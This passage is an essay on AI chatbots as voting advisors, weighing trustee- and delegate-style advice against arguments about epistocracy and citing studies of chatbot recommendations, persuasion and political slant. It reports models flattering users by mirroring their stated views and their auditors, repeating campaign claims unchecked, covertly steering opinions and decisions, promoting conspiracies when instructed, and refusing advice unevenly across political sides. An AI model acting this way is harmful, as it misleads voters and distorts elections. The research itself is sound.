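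A voter's informed preferences can differ from what is good for her. A rich voter may understand that a tax increase will cost her money and still support it because she thinks it fair. Her informed preference is to vote yes, while a trustee that considers only her welfare might vote no. Ahlstrom-Vij says explicitly that his claim is about what people prefer, not what is good for them. His argument therefore can't justify a trustee's advice unless that advice matches what the voter would choose once informed.

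The regression also specifies what it holds fixed, which a trustee-style language model does not. The model reads a biography that may mention the voter's party, religion and job, but nothing shows which of these constrained its answer. The MIT results suggest that party didn't constrain it much. On contested policies, the simulated votes of Republicans matched the models' default stance 19% of the time when the models acted as delegates and nearly 62% when they acted as long-term trustees.

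A change of 43 points is much larger than Althaus's average individual shift of 12.8, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and measured different things. Still, correcting people's knowledge doesn't usually seem to change their politics that much. It may now change them even less, since *Why information matters in politics*, a guide to this kind of modelling, reports that Ahlstrom-Vij found shrinking information effects in the United States on party preference and on issues such as immigration and gun laws. If an AI advisor moves most Republicans to the other side of an argument, it is probably doing something other than filling gaps in their knowledge.

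To estimate a voter's enlightened preferences, a developer could give a language model her values and the facts she has wrong, then ask how she would vote if she knew them. The aim would be right, but the model would have to predict how a real person changes her mind. Simulated participants failed to do this when researchers compared them with the people in America in One Room. Telling the voter the facts and letting her decide would be safer.

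### Informed or just partisan

Even the survey method may not measure informed preferences. The political scientist John Zaller found that people who do well on political quizzes have the most ideologically consistent opinions. They are better at recognizing messages that conflict with their existing outlook, and they reject them. Simulating a voter with a higher quiz score might therefore produce a more partisan version of that voter.

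Ahlstrom-Vij replies that being partisan in this sense needn't be bad. On his reading, Zaller describes a division of labour in which specialists work out which policies suit particular values, and attentive citizens learn from the specialists who share theirs. Once informed, a conservative and a socialist will disagree more clearly, and the model is not meant to remove that disagreement.

For this to work, partisans need to get the facts right, and Bartels gives reasons to doubt that they do. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said that the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, though it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels adds that such mistakes are often most common among people who do well on factual quizzes. If so, a model that raises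 voters' quiz scores may also give them more of the false beliefs that help decide their votes.

In *Political Knowledge*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2024) argues that dogmatism can protect knowledgeable people from misinformation. He simulated 500 agents who each received 100 pieces of information, some true and some false, from two parties. The less knowledgeable agents believed everything, while the knowledgeable ones believed only what came from their own party. When most of the information was false, the knowledgeable agents ended up less misinformed.

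But the knowledgeable agents did better only because they believed fewer messages. If the messages are split evenly between the parties and 70 of the 100 are false, an agent who believes everything gains 30 truths and 70 falsehoods. An agent who believes only one party gains about 15 truths and 35 falsehoods. An agent who ignored both parties would do better still. The simulation also makes both parties equally truthful, so it leaves out the problem in Bartels's examples, where people believed something false because it suited their own side.

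### Who specifies the model

The political scientist Arthur Lupia also objects that the quiz questions reflect what academics and journalists think citizens ought to know. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the questions are diagnostic, like a medical test. A competent voter doesn't need to know how many members of Parliament there are, but someone who follows politics will probably know it.

That is reasonable for a survey whose answers have no consequences. If the quiz helped decide elections, a party could drill its supporters on the six answers. The model would then treat those supporters as well informed and attribute some of their preferences to everyone else. Brennan suggests using an established test, such as the American citizenship exam, or letting voters choose the test democratically. An established test would be harder to rig, but its questions would be easier to learn in advance. López-Guerra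 notes that the people who write such a test could also bias its content.

A modeller can also steer the result by choosing what the model holds fixed. Another objection in the comments on the Cardiff post calls this "conceptual gerrymandering". A dishonest modeller could try thousands of specifications and keep the one that gives the result they want, much as a politician picks a map of electoral districts. In the referendum example, none of the five models would have given Leave a majority. But Ahlstrom-Vij's first three estimates differ by up to 3.8 points, more than the average gap between actual and informed results that Bartels found in presidential elections. In a close race, the choice of specification could easily decide who wins.

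The developer of an AI advisor can steer its advice without writing down a specification. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen have published their code, so a critic who thinks they should have held authoritarian attitudes fixed can add them and see whether the results change. A voter who suspects that a chatbot has changed more than her factual beliefs cannot run the same check.

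## How far AI advice moves votes, and in which direction

All three views assume that AI advice moves votes, and the worry about epistocracy also assumes that it moves them toward experts. The evidence for the second assumption has so far come from simulated voters and from models instructed to judge what was best for those voters. A voter who asks a chatbot whom to vote for gives no such instruction.

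### What chatbots recommend

The largest test of ordinary requests is the experiment from Japan's February 2026 election in which chatbots recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each request gave the voter's gender and region, and nearly all stated a position on one issue, such as defence spending or nuclear power. The model had to search the web and choose one of eleven parties.

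The recommendation depended almost entirely on the stated position. Depending on the issue and the model, that position could change the chance of a given recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender changed it by at most 7. For instance, opposing a constitutional amendment made a recommendation of the Japanese Communist Party 37 to 98 points more likely than stating no position.

On every issue where the Communists take a left-leaning position, at least one other party takes the same one. The Communists said in a newspaper questionnaire that they neither agreed nor disagreed with closer ties with China, while the Social Democrats agreed. Yet when a voter wanted closer ties, GPT-5 Mini became 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 42 points more likely. A general left-wing bias doesn't explain this well either, because when the voter stated no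 position, three of the five models named the conservative Liberal Democrats most often, and the other two usually declined to answer.

Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to what the models can read. The Communist Party's website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, are free and open to AI systems, while major Japanese newspapers have restricted AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Several of the models cited the party's site heavily, and models often classified party pages like these as independent news.

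That is probably only part of the explanation. Both versions of xAI's Grok cited newspapers more than party websites and still favoured the Communists. When the researchers repeated the test in March without web search, the effect became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but barely changed in two stronger models, GPT-5.4 (56 points with search, 60 without) and Claude Opus 4.6 (43 with, 42 without). Those two must have learned the association in training.

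*Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* (Erikson, 2026) describes a similar mistake in the Netherlands. The Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots around the October 2025 parliamentary election and found that they recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and skipped over parties in the political middle. It warned voters not to use them for voting advice. In a follow-up on the March 2026 municipal elections, chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, probably because they had less information about them.

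Gemini also recommended the AfD too often in Germany, so in all three countries the errors favoured parties nearer the political extremes. Perhaps a model names the party that appeared most often alongside a position in its training data, even if another party's programme fits the voter better. Whatever the cause, these errors don't look like a drift toward expert opinion.

With only two parties, a model has fewer ways to recommend the wrong one. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users* gave 12 models short self-descriptions from American voters, such as "I am socially and economically liberal", and asked whether to vote Democrat or Republican. The models refused 51.4% of the time, ranging from 7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 92% for Gemini 3 Flash. All 700 recommendations they gave matched the voter's stated side. The project is still in progress. Because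 it allowed only a party name or a refusal, it can't show what a chatbot might add in a real conversation.

Refusing to give advice can affect one political side more than the other. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini declined to advise 21% of voters with right-leaning positions and 16% of those with left-leaning ones. It declined to advise 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers.

### Leading, mirroring or erring

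Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Recommending Democrats to a liberal isn't sycophantic, because it is the right answer for a delegate-style advisor. But suppose a voter mistakenly believes that a tariff on imported food will make her groceries cheaper. An advisor that recommended the pro-tariff candidate without correcting her would be sycophantic. The Japanese and American tests can't detect this because they measured which party a model chose, not whether it corrected a voter's mistakes.

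Andrew Hall, Miyazaki's co-author, describes another kind of deference in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. He asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional election in Florida. It declined to recommend anyone, but explained the election and offered to compare the candidates with Hall's values. When a candidate claimed to care about affordability, the model repeated the claim without checking the candidate's voting record or whether economists had assessed his proposals. A competent trustee or a good delegate would check the record. Hall expects campaigns to start writing web pages for AI systems to repeat.

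On this evidence, current chatbots mostly mirror the position a voter states and then often get the party wrong. They do little to lead voters, at least toward expert positions. That could change if developers or voters asked them for the kind of judgment the MIT team sought with its trustee prompts.

Mirroring may also harden opinions less than people fear. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which researchers instructed an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views and showed no sign of strengthening them.

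### When an AI sets out to persuade

AI models are very good at changing people's minds when instructed to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, raised it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9.

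The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

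Estlund's defence of unequal influence covers influence that people gain by offering good reasons, so it wouldn't apply if 37 claims persuade mainly because there are so many of them. But Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person, and that would be a respectable way to change someone's mind.

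AI advice does not necessarily move people toward expert positions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote one. The direction of influence therefore depends heavily on who trains and instructs the model.

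Voters' views of candidates seem harder to shift than their views on policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from the summer of 2024 in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People who heard the case for the candidate they opposed moved two to four points toward that candidate on a 100-point scale. Press accounts disagree about which side moved more. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

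These points measure how strongly people support a candidate rather than how they vote. A voter whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

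The effects also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the shift remained a month after the conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This fading matters less when a voter asks for advice the night before an election.

### When it only gives advice

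Most people who ask a chatbot about an election don't ask it to argue with them, and ordinary conversation seems to have much smaller effects. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, it moved opinions by over 10 points more than when they gave it no such instruction. Without the instruction, they detected no effect and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

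Two experiments on charitable giving show the same contrast between persuasion and advice. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had Claude Opus 4.6 try to persuade them to donate it to Save the Children. Donations rose by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence when professional canvassers tried. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 advised participants on how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. The advice didn't change what they gave, but with only about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

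The closest test of neutral voting advice used a chatbot that drew its answers from official party documents. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* reports three experiments in which young adults learned more about where the parties stood but changed their voting preferences less. The chatbot informed people without trying to judge what was best for them, so the experiments provide little evidence about an AI that acts as a trustee.

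A trustee might also steer people covertly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

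The stealth result is reassuring about chatbots that people use for recipes and homework, but less so about voting advice, because someone who asks how to vote has raised the subject herself and is paying attention. Her conversation falls somewhere between the two conditions. No experiment has yet measured how trustee-style recommendations affect real votes.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary advice can have more than a negligible effect. In the voice conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an AI shifted people's opinions even when it wasn't instructed to push them in either direction. Older voting advice websites also seem to influence votes, though they don't argue at all. *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which found that the sites significantly affected how people voted. A study of the 2006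 Dutch election found an effect on party choice, especially among undecided voters.

People with no settled view may defer much more. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. On four decisions where experts could reasonably differ, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. If specialists do this in their own field, a voter choosing among unfamiliar candidates for county judge might well do the same.

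### A rough calculation

The effect on an election is easy to approximate:

shift in the total = share of voters advised × net shift among them

Suppose 12% of voters take AI advice, about four times the share of American adults who asked chatbots for voting suggestions in autumn 2026. If the advice raises one side's support among those voters by 21 points, that side's overall vote share would rise by 0.12 × 21, or about 2.5 points, enough to turn a tied two-way contest into a 52.5% to 47.5% win. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions.

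| Assumption | Share advised | Net shift among them | Shift in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation each | 12% | 21 points | 2.5 points |
| The same, but half already agree with the advisor | 12% | 10.5 points | 1.3 points |
| The same as the first row, at roughly current use | 3% | 21 points | 0.6 points |
| Stealth persuasion only | 12% | 1 point | 0.1 points |

The 21 points in the first row are closer to a ceiling than a forecast. They come from a conversation designed to persuade, and they measure views on one policy rather than a choice between candidates whom voters have known for years. A shift that large would also require every advisor to push the same way, because much of the effect cancels out if some users hear the case for one side and some for the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for persuasion on this scale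 outside experiments and found no evidence of it.

Still, it isn't a strict upper limit. In the contest for county judge, suppose the 12% who ask would otherwise have split evenly between two unknown names, but all vote for the one the advisor names. The net shift among them is then 50 points, which raises that candidate's share of the total vote by 6 points. Advisors may have the most power in contests that hardly anyone follows, where they also have the least information, judging by the Dutch municipal test.

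### One good advisor or many ordinary voters

Even if voters follow the advice and it is better than their own judgment, election results could still get worse. The reason is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which gives the miracle of aggregation a precise form. If 101 voters each have a 55% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it will almost never be wrong.

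Suppose all 101 voters instead follow an advisor that is right 80% of the time. Each voter becomes far more reliable, but the majority is now right only when the advisor is, so the group's accuracy falls from 84% to 80%.

However, the majority does better than it would with no advice if only a few people follow the advisor. When 12 of the 101 voters follow it and the other 89 think for themselves, the majority is right about 86% of the time. With 21 followers, the figure falls to about 81%, because a bloc of that size usually decides the result. In this example, the harm comes from the number of people who share the advisor, not from the quality of its advice.

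The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The question must have a right answer, which may be true for a consensus-backed policy but often isn't for a contested one. Voters must also be right more than half the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 16% of the time, and the advisor is much more accurate. If Caplan is right that voters are systematically wrong about economics, they are in this position at least on economic questions.

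It also requires voters' errors to be independent, but real voters watch the same news and belong to the same parties. Suppose each voter is right 65% of the time in three elections out of four, but only 25% of the time in the fourth, when a false story takes hold. Each voter's average accuracy is still 55%, but the majority is now right in only about 75% of elections. Adding more voters doesn't help, because the story misleads most of them too. The advisor, which is right 80% of the time, now does better than the majority. Whether a shared advisor makes an electorate wiser therefore depends on how often voters were already making the same errors.

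Several advisors could do better than one. If five advisors were each right 80% of the time, with independent errors and equal followings, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. The Japanese results suggest that real advisors' errors are far from independent.

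## Whether the advice favours some groups over others

An advisor might improve the average vote mostly by changing the votes of particular groups. A similar complaint about epistocracy, the demographic objection, is that giving knowledgeable people more power favours some social groups. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan grants that surveys of basic political knowledge routinely find that white people know more than black people, the rich more than the poor, the employed more than the unemployed, and men more than women. An electorate chosen by quiz would therefore overrepresent people who are already better off.

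### Unequal power and biased decisions

According to the unfairness version of the objection, such an electorate is unjust whatever it decides. If men had more power than women because they did better on a quiz, women would have grounds for complaint even if every law treated them well.

According to the bad-results version, people who know a lot about politics may share other traits that make them vote badly, and the harm could cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. Estlund aimed this version at Mill's plan to give extra votes to the educated. He accepts that education improves political judgment, but thinks the educated may also have more than their share of damaging biases, such as those of their race or class. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), illustrates the idea with a presidential candidate who understands international finance. That knowledge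 is useful in a president, but a voter might suspect that people who acquire it on Wall Street also lose interest in social justice, and so prefer a candidate who lacks that knowledge.

Estlund claims only that a reasonable person could think the educated are biased in this way, which is enough for his qualified acceptability requirement.

### How a test of knowledge can pick worse voters

The political scientists Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), show that the bad-results version doesn't depend on race or class. They compare political knowledge to statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher average risk than people who don't, because people mostly take them when their risk is already high. In the same way, knowledge could make every person a better voter while knowledgeable people, as a group, still voted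 worse than ignorant ones, depending on why they became knowledgeable.

Epistocrats themselves say that learning about politics brings a voter almost no practical benefit. Voters who learn anyway must have another motive, and for many it may be the pleasure of having their opinions confirmed or winning arguments. People without strong political opinions have fewer prejudices to defend but also less reason to learn, so most of those who passed a knowledge test would be partisans.

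Suppose 1,000 citizens choose between two candidates, one of whom is better. If they knew little, the 400 partisans would each have a 40% chance of picking the better candidate, and the 600 apathetic citizens would each have a 60% chance. Knowledge raises everyone's chance by 10 percentage points. Most of the partisans pass the test, and most of the apathetic citizens fail it.

| Citizens | Number | Chance of picking the better candidate |
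|---|---|---|
| Partisans who pass | 300 | 50% |
| Partisans who fail | 100 | 40% |
| Apathetic citizens who pass | 60 | 70% |
| Apathetic citizens who fail | 540 | 60% |

The 360 people who pass the test choose the better candidate 53% of the time on average, compared with 56% for all 1,000. The test therefore makes the electorate slightly worse at choosing, even though knowledge helped everyone who had it. If knowledge added 20 percentage points instead of 10, those who pass would be right 63% of the time, compared with 59% for the whole population, and the test would improve the electorate.

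Nobody can tell which of these cases a real country resembles without knowing which candidates were better, and voters disagree about that. Ingham and Wiens therefore conclude that nobody has given a good reason to expect better decisions from a tested electorate than from universal suffrage. They don't claim that universal suffrage produces better decisions.

### What Brennan and Gibbons reply

Brennan answers the unfairness version of the demographic objection by pointing out that advantaged citizens vote at higher rates in real democracies, even where voting is compulsory. Voters therefore never match the population, and if that mismatch is unjust in itself, universal suffrage is unjust too. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* he also argues that a concern for fair procedures doesn't lead to equal votes for everyone.

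He then ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give to the advantaged. Government by simulated oracle and the enfranchisement lottery rank above universal suffrage, while plural voting and restricted suffrage rank last, so he accepts that a voter exam would do worse on this measure than the democracy it replaced. His point about turnout also works better against people who object to any mismatch than against those who object to a law that creates one, because people who stayed at home can vote next time, unlike those who failed the exam.

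Brennan answers the bad-results version by arguing that voters mostly don't vote out of self-interest, so an electorate of advantaged people wouldn't simply vote for its own benefit. Ingham and Wiens reply that a biased electorate needn't be selfish or prejudiced. In one of their examples, most graduates belong to a dominant racial group. Minority voters distrust Party B because it has a history of stirring up racial division, so they vote for Party A. If Party A is the better choice this time for reasons unrelated to race, the less educated minority will vote correctly more often than the graduates, even if none of the graduates are bigots.

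They don't think the simulated oracle avoids this problem either. It can adjust for race, income and other traits that a survey records, but not for ambition or a love of argument if the survey didn't measure them. The enfranchisement lottery does avoid the problem if everyone it picks takes the training and then votes. But Brennan's version also requires people to pass, which brings the problem back, because partisans may try harder.

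In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (2025), Adam Gibbons uses the same reasoning against democracy. Poorly informed voters have biases too, Gibbons argues, and nobody can show in advance that these do less damage than the biases of the well informed. If we lived in an epistocracy and somebody proposed universal suffrage, we would have no more reason to expect better decisions from it than we now have to expect them from a voter exam. Gibbons raises the same doubt about lowering the voting age and about giving young people's votes more weight for the sake of the long-term future. The doubt also applies to the old argument that women's votes would improve government, but not to the argument that excluding women was unjust.

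Gibbons agrees that democracies have a good record, but notes that some institutions run by experts, such as independent central banks, do too, and that neither kind of record shows what a particular new reform would do. Mulligan goes further and argues that an objection can't be sound if it rules out democracy along with epistocracy. Gibbons's conclusion seems safer. The bad-results version doesn't favour either system, but it means anyone who promises that giving some group more power will improve decisions needs evidence about that group and those decisions.

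### Whose views the advisor overrides

An AI voting advisor doesn't take away anyone's vote, so the unfairness version applies only if the advisor treats the people who consult it unequally. The MIT experiment found a large difference of this kind. The table gives Fulay and colleagues' figures, averaged over the four models, for how often votes agreed with the models' default stance on contested policies and with experts on consensus-backed ones. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the net share of the original disagreement that disappeared.

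| Profiles | Policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Contested | 19% | 62% | 53% |
| Independents | Contested | 78% | 81% | 14% |
| Democrats | Contested | 92% | 86% | None (it grew) |
| Income under $50,000 | Contested | 54% | 76% | 48% |
| Income over $100,000 | Contested | 73% | 78% | 19% |
| Republicans | Consensus-backed | 68% | 87% | 59% |
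| Income under $50,000 | Consensus-backed | 79% | 88% | 43% |

Republicans made up 36 of the 100 profiles. On contested policies, their shift alone would have raised overall agreement with the default by about 15 points, and the party figures imply a total rise of about 14. All of the drift toward the models' own positions therefore came from Republican votes, while Democrats moved slightly the other way. The gap between the two parties was 73 points when the models acted as delegates and 24 points when they acted as trustees.

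A trustee that gave less weight to party would produce both movements, since it would pull Republicans and Democrats toward the same figure. Republicans also had much further to move. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the models removed about half of the disagreement among poorer voters and less than a fifth of it among richer ones.

The income result may partly reflect the party result. Fulay and colleagues report the breakdowns by income and party separately, and if GPT-4o made many of its poorer characters Republicans, those characters' votes would shift because of their party.

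Any advisor with a position will go against some people's views more than others'. But if a Democrat and a Republican consulted the same trustee, the Democrat would get roughly the advice a delegate-style advisor would have given her, while the Republican would often be told to vote against his own views. If neither had been told about this difference, the Republican would have a fair complaint, even though he kept his vote and could ignore the advice.

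### Whose experts the advisor consults

The four models in the MIT experiment are out of date, but most current models still seem to lean the same way, at least when someone asks for an opinion. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2025 test of frontier models on 2,500 political statements, in which every model came out left of centre. The Washington Post put political questions to newer models in June 2026. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer, while more than 90% of the answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had arguments from both sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its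 answers and arguments from both sides in 57%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

The Post limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second view and may have made some models look more one-sided than they are in normal conversation.

When the question is about candidates, the models no longer lean the same way. In October 2026 Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time. They agreed in fewer than one race in ten. GPT chose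 the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

These percentages leave out refusals, which were common. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that, in the main sample of 479 races, GPT refused 313 out of 1,437 times and Grok refused 375. The researchers used the interface for software developers, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the same question. OpenAI objected that the test therefore doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. But according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh later used some simple prompts to get recommendations from the apps, and these largely matched the earlier results.

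Voters who think they are getting expert judgment may be getting the views of campaigners, depending on which sources a model searches. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of the activist group Turning Point Action in 23%, and posts on X in 41%, along with nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.

Other ways of measuring slant find less of it. Anthropic scores models on whether they treat paired requests from the left and the right equally well. In November 2025 it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic makes Claude, and it acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. The Swedish study of AI writing assistance compared about 148,000 texts with the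 positions of the parties in parliament. Five of its six models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok was the exception, mainly on migration, crime and gender.

A model can pass Anthropic's test and fail Convovo's. It might write equally good essays for both parties but still strongly favour one when made to choose, and that choice is what matters for voting advice.

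Some of the measured slant may also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six frontier models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the person asking said about themselves. Across 30,990 responses, they found that the usual left-leaning results partly reflect models adapting to the kind of person who appears to be testing them. A voter who says he is conservative might therefore get more conservative answers than the audits suggest. This fits the American test in which every recommendation matched the voter's stated side.

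So a model's own leanings probably matter most for people who tell it least about their politics. Many of them will be voters who don't follow politics closely, and Brennan's survey evidence suggests that they will more often be poor than rich. A model will follow the priorities that a well-informed user names, but if someone just asks whom to vote for, one company's model may recommend a Democrat and another's a Republican.

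Ingham and Wiens's argument also applies to AI advice, even though nobody is testing voters. Developers who want a knowledgeable advisor have to choose the papers, websites and human raters that shape it, and knowledgeable sources may share other traits. Economists, for instance, have more schooling and higher incomes than most of the people the advice would reach.

This isn't always a problem. Ingham and Wiens give the example of engineers choosing between two designs for a bridge. The engineers may differ from the public in class and gender, but those differences don't affect which design is better, so it is safe to leave the choice to them. The same applies to the question of whether fluoride at the usual dose harms people. But even if economists could agree on the effects of raising the minimum wage, someone would still have to decide how many lost jobs would be too many, and a professor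 with a secure post might answer that differently from a waiter. When the advice depends on such judgments, the experts' knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will do better than the voters they replace.

As Gibbons would point out, the waiter has biases too, so the argument doesn't show that voters would do better without the advisor. His scepticism puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change, but in this case nobody proposed one, because people started asking chatbots on their own.

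### Who uses the advisor

Advice can also create inequality between those who take it and those who don't. In Pew's October 2026 survey, adults under 50 were nearly three times as likely as older adults to use chatbots for election information. If the advice is good, younger voters get more of what they want from their votes. That might reduce an existing inequality, since Brennan counts the middle-aged among the groups with high turnout. If the advice is bad, younger voters get less of what they want, and the older voters who ignored it gain relative influence.

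The gap could also matter if many people in one group follow the same advisor. Malcolm argues in *Epistocracy and Public Interests* that a practical advantage of universal suffrage is that governments must take account of the interests of everyone who can vote or risk losing power. That pressure depends on voters reacting to how a government treats them. Suppose most low-income voters in a city follow a chatbot's recommendations, and the chatbot gives little weight to bus fares. A mayor who doubles the fares has less to fear from those voters, although each of them still has a vote. The mayor then has more reason to learn how the chatbot assesses candidates than to respond to those voters' concerns.

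A good advisor would ask its users what bothered them and would hear about the fares. The risk is greatest when an advisor relies on a profile, or on its own idea of what people with low incomes need.

### Correcting voters or replacing their views

The results for Republican and low-income profiles can be explained without bias. A doctor who advises a hundred patients against smoking changes only the smokers' behaviour, but nobody would call the doctor biased against smokers. If some groups' views are further from the evidence than others', an honest advisor will change those groups' votes most. An advisor that changed every group's votes equally would be ignoring those differences.

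On consensus-backed policies, the Republican profiles started well below full agreement with experts and ended at 87%. Low-income voters may gain the most from AI advice, since they have less time and money to inform themselves. The deliberative polls behind *DeliberationBench* suggest that better information would also bring the parties somewhat closer together.

But if the trustees were mainly correcting factual mistakes, they should have overridden voters far more often where experts agree than where they don't. They overrode Republicans and low-income profiles about as often in both cases. They removed 59% of Republicans' disagreement on consensus-backed policies and 53% on contested ones. For low-income profiles, the figures were 43% and 48%.

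A defender of the trustees could say that they were correcting voters' mistakes about their own interests rather than about the facts. A poor Republican, for example, might really be better off with universal healthcare, even if his party opposes it. That is reasonable for one voter, but if it explained the whole sample, the advice to rich and poor should differ more under trustees, because several of the contested policies would take money from the rich to pay for pensions, housing or healthcare. Instead the gap shrank. Agreement with the default differed by 19 points between low and high earners when the models acted as delegates, and by only 2 points when they acted as trustees. It would be a strange coincidence if such varied policies were equally good for both groups.

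Because the trustees scored only personal benefit, they could also decide against a voter who opposes abortion on religious grounds without disagreeing with her about any fact. Groups whose politics rest on this kind of belief will be overridden more often, whichever party they belong to.

Correction plausibly explains part of the movement on consensus-backed policies, but replacement better explains what happened on the contested ones. Both judgments are tentative because the voters were simulated. If the models exaggerated how Republicans would vote before receiving advice, some of the 43-point shift only reverses that exaggeration.

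### What would tell the two apart

An experiment with real people could separate them. Researchers would recruit voters from each party and income group, ask how they would vote on each policy, and have a trustee-style advisor make its recommendations without showing them to anyone. People from both parties would check the facts that the advisor had relied on. Researchers would then give those facts to a random half of each group and ask everyone again how they would vote.

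If the advisor is correcting mistakes, Republicans who learn the facts should move most of the way to its recommendations without its advice. If a short quiz shows that they have learned the facts but they still vote much as before, the remaining gap between their votes and the recommendations is the advisor's own contribution. Suppose the advisor would change 43 votes in a hundred and the facts alone change 8. Then correcting the mistakes those facts could fix accounts for at most about a fifth of the advisor's effect on that group.

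The random assignment is important because of Ingham and Wiens's argument. Republicans who already know a lot may differ from those who don't in whatever led them to learn, so simply comparing the two groups, though easier, might not isolate the effect of knowledge.

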